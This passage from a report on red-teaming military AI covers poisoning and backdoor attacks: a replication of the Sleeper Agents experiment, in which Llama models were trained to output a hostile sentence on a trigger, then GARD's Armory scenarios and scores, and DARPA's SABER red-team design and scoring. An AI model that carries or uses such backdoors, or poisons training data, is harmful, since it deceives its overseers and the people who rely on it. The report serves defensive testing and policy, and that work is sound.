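The way the red team plants a backdoor can also affect the result. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the Sleeper Agents experiment with two open Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models to repeat a hostile sentence when a trigger appeared, then tested whether further training removed this behaviour. The outcome depended on the model, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and whether the training examples included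 written reasoning. Written reasoning seemed to make the backdoor easier to remove, whereas in the original experiment it made removal harder.

A repair that removes the red team's backdoor may still leave one planted by an opponent. The red team can reduce this risk by planting the same backdoor in several ways, and the army should count a repair as successful only if it removes the backdoor in every case.

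### DARPA's GARD programme

The largest public effort to make this kind of testing routine in defence was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental research. DARPA (2019) criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific attacks their designers had chosen in advance. GARD was meant to produce a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable, defences that work against broad categories of attack, and realistic ways to test them.

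According to DARPA's *GARD*, the agency's page on the programme, common tests relied on simplistic measures that might have little to do with security. GARD instead built its tests around scenarios, which specify the task, the data, the attacker's aims and what he is able to do. Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google produced four public resources:

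- Armory, a platform for running attacks against defences in a repeatable way
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library of attacks and defences
- APRICOT, over 1,000 photographs of scenes with printed patches meant to fool object detectors
- Google's self-study materials, which include deliberately simple defences that researchers can practise on

Armory uses the attacks and defences in ART, which predates the programme. ART covers poisoning and evasion, as well as attacks that copy a model or extract private information from it. Researchers can use Armory to test a defence against known attacks and then change the scenario to see whether the result holds (DARPA, 2021).

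The programme was unusually open for a defence project. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a note from the Pentagon's operational test office, names Bruce Draper as the programme's leader. MeriTalk reports that he compared machine learning with cryptography, which has improved because its practitioners let others "take a run at things". An army could follow this example by publishing its test methods while keeping its launcher tiles secret.

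In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that DARPA had passed defensive tools from its GARD programme to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The transfer shows that the Pentagon wanted the tools, but not how many military programmes have used them. DARPA later began SABER, which uses red teams to assess AI in battlefield systems.

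### Armory's poisoning scenarios and results

Armory's *Scenarios* lists five groups of poisoning tests.

| Scenario | What the attacker does | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label backdoor | Adds a trigger to examples and gives them a false label | Traffic signs, overhead scenes, small photographs, spoken commands |
| Clean-label backdoor | Adds a trigger and faint changes to images but leaves the labels alone | Traffic signs, overhead scenes |
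| Witches' Brew | Faintly alters images so that the model gets a few chosen test images wrong | Traffic signs, small photographs |
| Sleeper Agent | Faintly alters images to create a backdoor without showing the trigger in them | Small photographs |
| Object detection | Makes a detector misname, miss or invent objects | Everyday scenes |

The Sleeper Agent scenario is unrelated to the experiment on language models. For spoken commands, the trigger is a short sound such as a whistle or a clap. Each scenario comes with the same defences for comparison, including activation clustering, spectral signatures and the perfect and random filters.

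The traffic-sign scenario closely resembles the army's situation. An earlier edition of Armory's documentation describes a system that needs continuous training and gets its data from less trustworthy outside sources. The dataset has more than 50,000 images in 43 classes, and the poison makes up 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the training data. Evaluators attack each defence with and without knowledge of the model, and also adapt their attacks to the defence. For attacks without knowledge of the model, they design the attack on another model that they have kept from the defenders.

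The published results are incomplete. The earlier edition left the scores for the traffic-sign scenario blank. The later edition links to results for most of the poisoning scenarios, but lists the object detection results as still to come. Object detection is the scenario most similar to finding launchers, so the missing results limit what an army can learn from the platform.

Armory's guides give fuller scores for evasion. These scores don't measure protection of training data, but they show that a defence can do well in one test and fail in the next. The table gives some of them, including satellite results from Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation*. The satellite scores are average precision, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, and the other scores are accuracy. On both scales, 1 is perfect.

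| Task | Attack | Clean images, no defence | Under attack, no defence | Clean images, defended | Under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in satellite images | Patch 50 pixels wide | 0.284 | 0.142 | 0.232 | 0.139 |
| Finding objects in satellite images | Patch 100 pixels wide | 0.284 | 0.076 | 0.232 | 0.092 |
| Classifying terrain from radar and optical images | Patch on 5% of the radar image | 0.583 | 0.00 | 0.556 | 0.00 |
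| Recognising actions in video | Very faint changes | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Recognising actions in video | Faint changes, almost four times as strong | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Recognising actions in video | Patch on 10% of the picture | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The defence in each case is compression, which discards fine detail, including some of the attacker's changes. It restored most of the model's accuracy against very faint changes to video, but most of that benefit disappeared when the changes were stronger, and it didn't help against a patch. On satellite images, compression lowered performance on unaltered images and gave almost no improvement under attack. These are only basic defences included for comparison, and most of the tests used 100 images (1,000 for terrain), so small differences may be due to chance.

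DARPA lists a platform, a toolbox, a dataset and training materials as resources from GARD, but no defence that works against broad categories of attack, which was one of the programme's main aims. GARD seems to have done more to improve testing than to develop such a defence.

### How defenders come to fit known attacks

A team that tests against the same attacks for long enough will get good at stopping those attacks, even if nobody cheats. Suppose developers try ten settings of a screen on the same 20 poisoned datasets, and each setting would stop 80 per cent of attacks in the long run. If the settings make their mistakes independently, there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of them stops 18 or more of the 20. The developers will pick that one and report a detection rate of 90 per cent or higher, but it will still stop only 80 per cent of new attacks in the long run.

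Repairs can also fit one attack too closely. After seeing an attack that uses white squares on roofs, developers may write a rule that looks for white squares. The rule catches the old attack when they repeat it but misses one that uses a grey stripe.

A *sequestered test set*, which the defence's developers never see, reveals this. For the detector, it should contain markings, vehicle types and attack methods that the developers haven't seen, since new pictures of the same white square would test very little. As in TrojAI, a separate group should hold the set, run the developers' software itself and limit the number of attempts. It should also replace the set periodically, because each score reveals something about the set. GARD had a less strict version of this separation, and Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* lists results for development data and test data separately.

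The red team may also narrow its attacks after several rounds, because its members have learned which ones the army takes seriously. A new team won't have this habit, but it needs time to learn how the system works. The army can get both experience and a fresh view by keeping some people who know every repair and bringing in others who receive only the documents. If only the experienced group can beat the controls, the defence may depend on the opponent not knowing how it works.

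### When to stop

The army should decide what counts as a pass before the first round, or it will be tempted to stop after the first good result. It might require an attack success rate below 10 per cent for every launcher type, no more than one clean dataset in ten held up, and a loss of clean accuracy of no more than half a percentage point. The detector in the invented example would not pass after the second repair, because attack success is still 12 per cent and the controls hold up a quarter of the clean copies.

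Deciding in advance also keeps the statistics valid. A control with a true miss rate of 5 per cent has a 4.6 per cent chance of passing 60 trials without a miss. If the army runs the whole test ten times without changing anything, the chance of at least one clean run rises to about 38 per cent, so reporting only that run would be misleading. After a failed test and a repair, the count should restart at zero.

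Once the limits are met, the army can reasonably stop testing when two fresh red teams in a row, each with a fixed amount of time, fail to find an attack that exceeds them. It can also stop when poisoning is no longer the easiest way to hide a launcher. If a camouflage net works just as well and costs far less than staging hundreds of scenes, the money is better spent on countering camouflage.

If every repair is expensive and the next attack always gets through, the team should stop. The army can then restrict the detector to tasks where an analyst checks the images anyway, or not use it.

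A pass also goes out of date when a new labelling contractor, a new pretrained model or a large batch of field data changes the system that the red team tested. The army should then repeat the old attacks, which takes little work once the software exists. It should bring back the red team if the change is large or if researchers publish a new kind of attack.

### Whether testing is worthwhile without proof

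The main objection to repeated attack and repair is that testing can't prove a system secure. The red team tries a few dozen attacks, so an opponent can succeed with just one that nobody tried. Certificates do offer proof, but only against limited changes to the data, and a good test score can give people the same false confidence as a certificate.

The objection is correct about passed tests, but one successful attack is enough to show that a control doesn't do what the army thought. In the example, the first round showed that the label audit stopped barely a third of the attacks, which the army might otherwise have learned only in a war. Without such tests, it would have to rely on success rates measured on other people's data, and GARD's results suggest that these may not hold when the attack changes.

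Supporters of testing also argue that each repair makes an attack more expensive, but the red team may overestimate the attacker's cost, because the opponent could know a cheaper attack than any the red team found. The increase also has to be large enough to matter to the opponent. Two hundred marked trucks might be out of reach for a small armed group but would be a minor expense for a large army.

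The tests are still immature. Cinà and colleagues end their article on poisoning with open problems that limit the development of test methods and benchmarks. Without agreed benchmarks, a ministry can't easily compare the scores that two suppliers report, because each supplier may have assumed a different attacker. The ministry can avoid this problem by specifying the attacker's access and budget in the contract and having the same red team test both products.

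## Military red teams and the rules that require testing

A red team can poison a copy of the training set and measure what happens to the detector. Because the team was given the copy, this test doesn't show whether an opponent could get poisoned data into the real data store. It also doesn't show whether a missed launcher would change the outcome of a mission. Testing both requires the complete system (the drone, its sensors and radio links, the data store, and the software that retrains the model), and the testers have to find their own way into it.

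On a proving ground, a trigger has to work on a real vehicle in real light and weather. The measure of success also changes, because a detector that mislabels a launcher in one frame and labels it correctly in the next may still complete its mission.

In late 2023 the United States, Britain and Australia tested robotic ground vehicles in South Australia, in a trial called TORVICE. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) reports that Australian scientists simulated attacks from electronic warfare, electro-optical and navigation systems. A Pentagon official called it "rigorous red teaming". These attacks reach a vehicle while it is driving, so a vehicle that survives them may still have learned from poisoned data.

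### The aim of SABER

In March 2025 DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a two-year programme to build a red team for complete military systems. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, manages the programme. SABER covers models that interpret sensor data, such as object detectors, but not language models.

DARPA started SABER because most published attacks on AI took place under conditions an opponent would not have. Researchers often had full access to the model and complete control of its input. According to the programme's web page, *SABER*, nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

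The real danger could be smaller than the laboratory results suggest. DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) treats those results as an upper bound that attacks may never reach in practice. But the danger could also be larger, because the experiments usually tried one attack at a time. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said the agency hadn't fully explored how an adversary might combine attacks. For example, an intruder could steal a model from a drone and use it to design a better camouflage pattern.

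### Who attacks, who defends and what they test

SABER's red team consists of contractors and a government team. The contractors build tools for attacking AI, and one of them combines the tools into a single kit. The government team plans the attacks, carries them out and measures the effect. The blue team consists of developers who already have a working vehicle or drone and lend it to the programme.

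The red team attacks a ground vehicle first and a drone second.

| | Ground exercise | Air exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| System | Self-driving off-road vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, radar and lidar (laser ranging) | Optical and perhaps thermal |
| Blue team's goal | Drive to a set point quickly | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
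| Red team's goal | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Make more missions fail |

Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week each, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. It then has two or three months between experiments to improve its methods. This resembles the cycle of attack and repair described earlier, except that only the attackers are required to improve.

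The red team starts without passwords, model parameters or backdoors in the sensors. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the government will vary how much the attackers know, from full access to almost none. This should help show which results depend on inside knowledge. The agency also plans to experiment with how easily the blue team can notice an attack.

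The programme scores the red team by a formula. In slightly simplified notation:

> effectiveness = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack and C is the attack's cost, both scaled between 0 and 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise 10 per cent above the baseline in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

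Suppose all three weights are equal and a vehicle drives at 20 km/h. A printed patch slows it to 12 km/h, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5 and C is 0.4, the score is 2. If the red team then makes the same patch faster and more cheaply, lowering T to 0.25 and C to 0.2, the score rises to about 2.86. This meets the final target, even though the patch slows the vehicle no more than before.

Cost and speed matter to an opponent, but the formula may make poisoning look unattractive because the attacker has to wait for the developers to retrain. If poisoning slowed the vehicle to 8 km/h, with T at 0.9 and C at 0.5, it would score only 1.67, lower than the first patch's score. An opponent preparing for a war next year might not mind the wait. DARPA can change the weights between exercises. Anyone who compares attacks on training data with other attacks should look at P separately.

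### How far SABER covers training data

The solicitation clearly allows poisoning. Each exercise is to include a working copy of the pipeline that trains and retrains the model, and the government team may attack any part of it. In DARPA's example, a red team breaks into a data store and alters the data so that a vehicle does badly in one environment but still performs well on test ranges.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a set of slides by Bastian (2025), includes a diagram of the pipeline that marks eight places to attack. The red team can stage scenes so that misleading images enter the training data, or it can get into the database. It can also alter the model directly or place a backdoor's trigger in front of the finished system. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had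 concentrated too much on the model and neglected the pipeline around it.

The blue team is less certain to retrain its model on the poisoned data. One applicant asked for a guarantee that it would do so before or during the field test. DARPA answered that there were "no guarantees necessarily", but added, "we will test poisoned data pipelines." If nobody retrains the model, a red team could get 200 staged images into the store and the vehicle would drive just as well. An observer might wrongly conclude that the controls had worked.

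The government team could avoid this by reporting both whether the poison got past the controls and how much damage it did to a separate copy of the model. The team would train that copy on the poison whatever the blue team did. Testing the copy would also show whether poison planted in the third month of an exercise had any effect by the sixth.

Even a full test of retraining would leave out much of the data supply chain. The diagram includes sensors, storage, curation and training, but not labelling contractors or outside companies that trained a model earlier. These contractors and companies may have done their work long before the exercise begins.

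This matters for the ground vehicle in particular. An applicant's question to DARPA assumed that the vehicle would come from RACER, the agency's programme for off-road driving, and DARPA's answer neither confirmed nor corrected this. Daigle (2026) reports in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* that RACER produced algorithms, datasets and neural networks that can run on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. If somebody had corrupted one of those datasets, the fault could spread to many kinds of vehicle. SABER's score might never expose it, because the vehicle would have the same fault with or without the red team's attack.

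### The awards and the missing results

The three public awards total about $12.6 million. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). The procurement website BidPulsar lists a $4,699,075 award to Lockheed Martin in the same month. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract, on which it works with Scientific Systems Company and leads the development of attacks in the physical world.

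The contractors are building attacks, so the title of the article on BAE is slightly misleading. DARPA told applicants that SABER "is not interested in defense". The red team will share its findings with the blue team, but making the vehicles more robust is outside the programme. If a developer repairs a fault between experiments, nobody has to test the repair, although the red team may well try the same attack again.

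DARPA had planned to start SABER in early November 2025. If February 2026 counts as the first month, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published results from any experiment by late 2026. Later results may stay secret, since the agency expects some of the work to be classified and must approve anything the contractors publish. For now, SABER is evidence that DARPA takes poisoning seriously enough to plan tests of it, but it provides no success rate for an attack or a defence.

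### What American law requires

SABER is a research programme, so a military unit with a new detector is not required to take part. Congress created broader requirements in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025.

In section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to adopt a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days (by 16 June 2026). The policy must cover model tampering and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing and monitoring systems so that they withstand corruption and unauthorised manipulation. The phrase "data poisoning" does not appear in the section. Congress also asked for a report by 31 August 2026 on how well the department's existing practices work and where the gaps are.

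Section 1513 is more useful to someone protecting training data. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a new security framework to address "data poisoning risks", tampering and insider threats. The framework covers the data used to develop a system as well as the finished model. The Secretary must then change the Pentagon's procurement regulations, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework. Lawfare notes that the standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts.

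Congress set a deadline for an update on the framework's progress but none for finishing it. It also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which could favour large commercial models over a small vehicle detector. But security must also be proportionate to the harm that tampering could cause, and tampering with even a small model can do a lot of harm if the model selects targets.

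A third provision, section 1533, covers model assessment. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), a team led by the Pentagon's chief AI officer must write a standard framework by 1 June 2027, and the Secretary must assess all major AI systems by 1 January 2028. Among other conditions, a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A launcher detector used by only 300 drone operators would be exempt, even if its mistakes could be serious.

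| Section | Whom it binds | Whether it names data poisoning | Whether it requires a new test after data or models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | The Pentagon | No, but it names tampering and supply chain attacks | No explicit duty, though the policy must cover testing and monitoring |
| 1513 | The Pentagon, and contractors once the rules change | Yes | No explicit duty, though the framework must cover continuous monitoring |
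| 1533 | The Pentagon | No | No explicit duty, though the framework must set periods for validating models |

The validation periods in section 1533 come closest to repeated testing, but periodic validation can miss poisoned data that enters between tests. If the Pentagon validated the detector every January and the developers retrained it every month, poisoned data added in February could stay in use for eleven months. A better rule would require a new test after each significant change.

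The act also directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by other countries, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). As with the NSA's earlier sheet on data security, suppliers must follow this guidance only if a contract or regulation adopts it.

No successor for fiscal 2027 had become law by mid-November 2026. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, while a Senate vote to begin debate had failed a week earlier. The House bill would create a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme could help the army in the earlier example if a supplier found poison in tiles that several units had used. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security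 Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future after the November elections as uncertain and politically complicated.

### Test guidance and British policy

The Pentagon has an established method for testing ordinary cybersecurity, and Bastian's slides list the six phases from its 2020 guidebook. Testers first study the security requirements, then the places an attacker could reach. They look for weaknesses with the developers, then attack the system while it is still in development. Once the system is ready for operational testing, they search for weaknesses again with the developers' help, and finally attack it as an opponent would.

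In 2025, Bastian found only rough equivalents of the first three phases for AI security, and none for the rest. A detector could therefore pass every phase of a cybersecurity test without anyone trying to poison it.

The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires a system to go through testing again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning. The rule fits retraining and binds the department, but it covers weapon systems, so it may not apply to a detector that only sorts images for analysts. A general duty to retest also doesn't ensure that anybody tests for poisoning, because developers could repeat the usual accuracy tests, which a backdoored model would pass.

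Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, in November 2024. People in the ministry must follow the instructions in its first part, but the directive does not apply directly to companies. A British supplier has to reveal its data sources or pay for a new red-team test only if the ministry puts those duties in the contract.

The British government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research in the same month. Its partners include Plexal and Oxford University, which produced the supply chain survey described earlier. The laboratory does research and cannot make a contractor test anything. It helps the ministry by finding attacks and test methods that a later directive or contract could require.

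### Getting suppliers to disclose and retest

Much therefore depends on contracts, and a supplier may not want to accept strict terms. A company that sells a pretrained model may regard its list of data sources as a trade secret, or may never have kept a complete one. There is little public evidence on how often defence contractors refuse to disclose their data sources.

Section 1513 applies to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI. A labelling company that works only for a contractor has no such agreement, so its duties depend on which requirements the contractor passes on. The 2027 bills may not close this gap. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that both versions would give the government broader default rights to use what contractors deliver, but the Senate version leaves open how these rights would reach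 commercial suppliers and subcontractors. A right to use data is also different from a right to know where it came from.

The army in the example could ask its detector supplier to agree to the following terms:

- It names every source of training data and every subcontractor that can alter the data or labels. If it won't tell the army, it gives the list to an assessor whom both sides trust.
- It tells the army before changing a source, a labelling contractor or the pretrained model.
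- It reruns a stored set of attacks on every new version and hands over all the results, including failures.
- It gives the army's red team an isolated copy of its pipeline to poison.
- It pays for a repeat test if the first one fails, while the army pays for tests after changes that the army requested.

The last term matters because a supplier that must pay for every retest has a reason to call each change small. A large commercial developer could still refuse all five terms if the army is a minor customer. The army can then look for another supplier or limit what it uses the model for.

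### Secret findings and too few testers

Secrecy can stop a finding from reaching the person who could fix the fault. Everyone who attends a SABER exercise needs at least a SECRET clearance. A red team might discover that a certain roof marking plants a backdoor once it appears in about 150 image tiles. If that result is secret, the labelling contractor's supervisors, who see the tiles first, may never hear of it.

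The army can often tell a supplier what to do without explaining why. It could tell the labelling contractor to report any roof marking that appears on more than 20 vehicles of one type, without revealing which marking worked or how well. Such instructions are less useful for complicated faults, because engineers usually need to reproduce a fault to repair it. The contract for a sensitive system should therefore require each supplier that can change the data to have a few engineers with security clearance.

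Testers are also scarce. A SABER red team needs people who understand machine learning, network intrusion, electronic warfare and the making of physical decoys, and nearly all of them need clearances. Bastian said in 2025 that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams, and that the department had no site where the teams could combine physical and digital attacks. He hopes software will eventually recommend attacks to try on a given system. This would save the experts' time, but software that learned from past exercises might keep choosing attacks the defenders already know.

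### Testing against a delivery date

SABER takes two years to examine systems that the military might field within one to three years, so some could be in use before the red team finishes. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a proposal in the 2027 House defense bill to speed up the security approval and deployment of AI models on the Pentagon's own platforms.

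A slow test can be out of date by the time it ends. If a full red-team exercise takes six weeks and the army retrains its detector every fortnight, three newer versions will exist when the results arrive. For most versions, testers can only rerun the old attacks automatically.

Sometimes a commander will need the detector before the tests are complete, and an untested detector may still be better than none. The army could then approve it for 60 days, only for images that an analyst also checks, and let the approval expire if the red team hasn't finished testing by then. Without an expiry date, the commander has little reason to give up a working detector for a test that it might fail.
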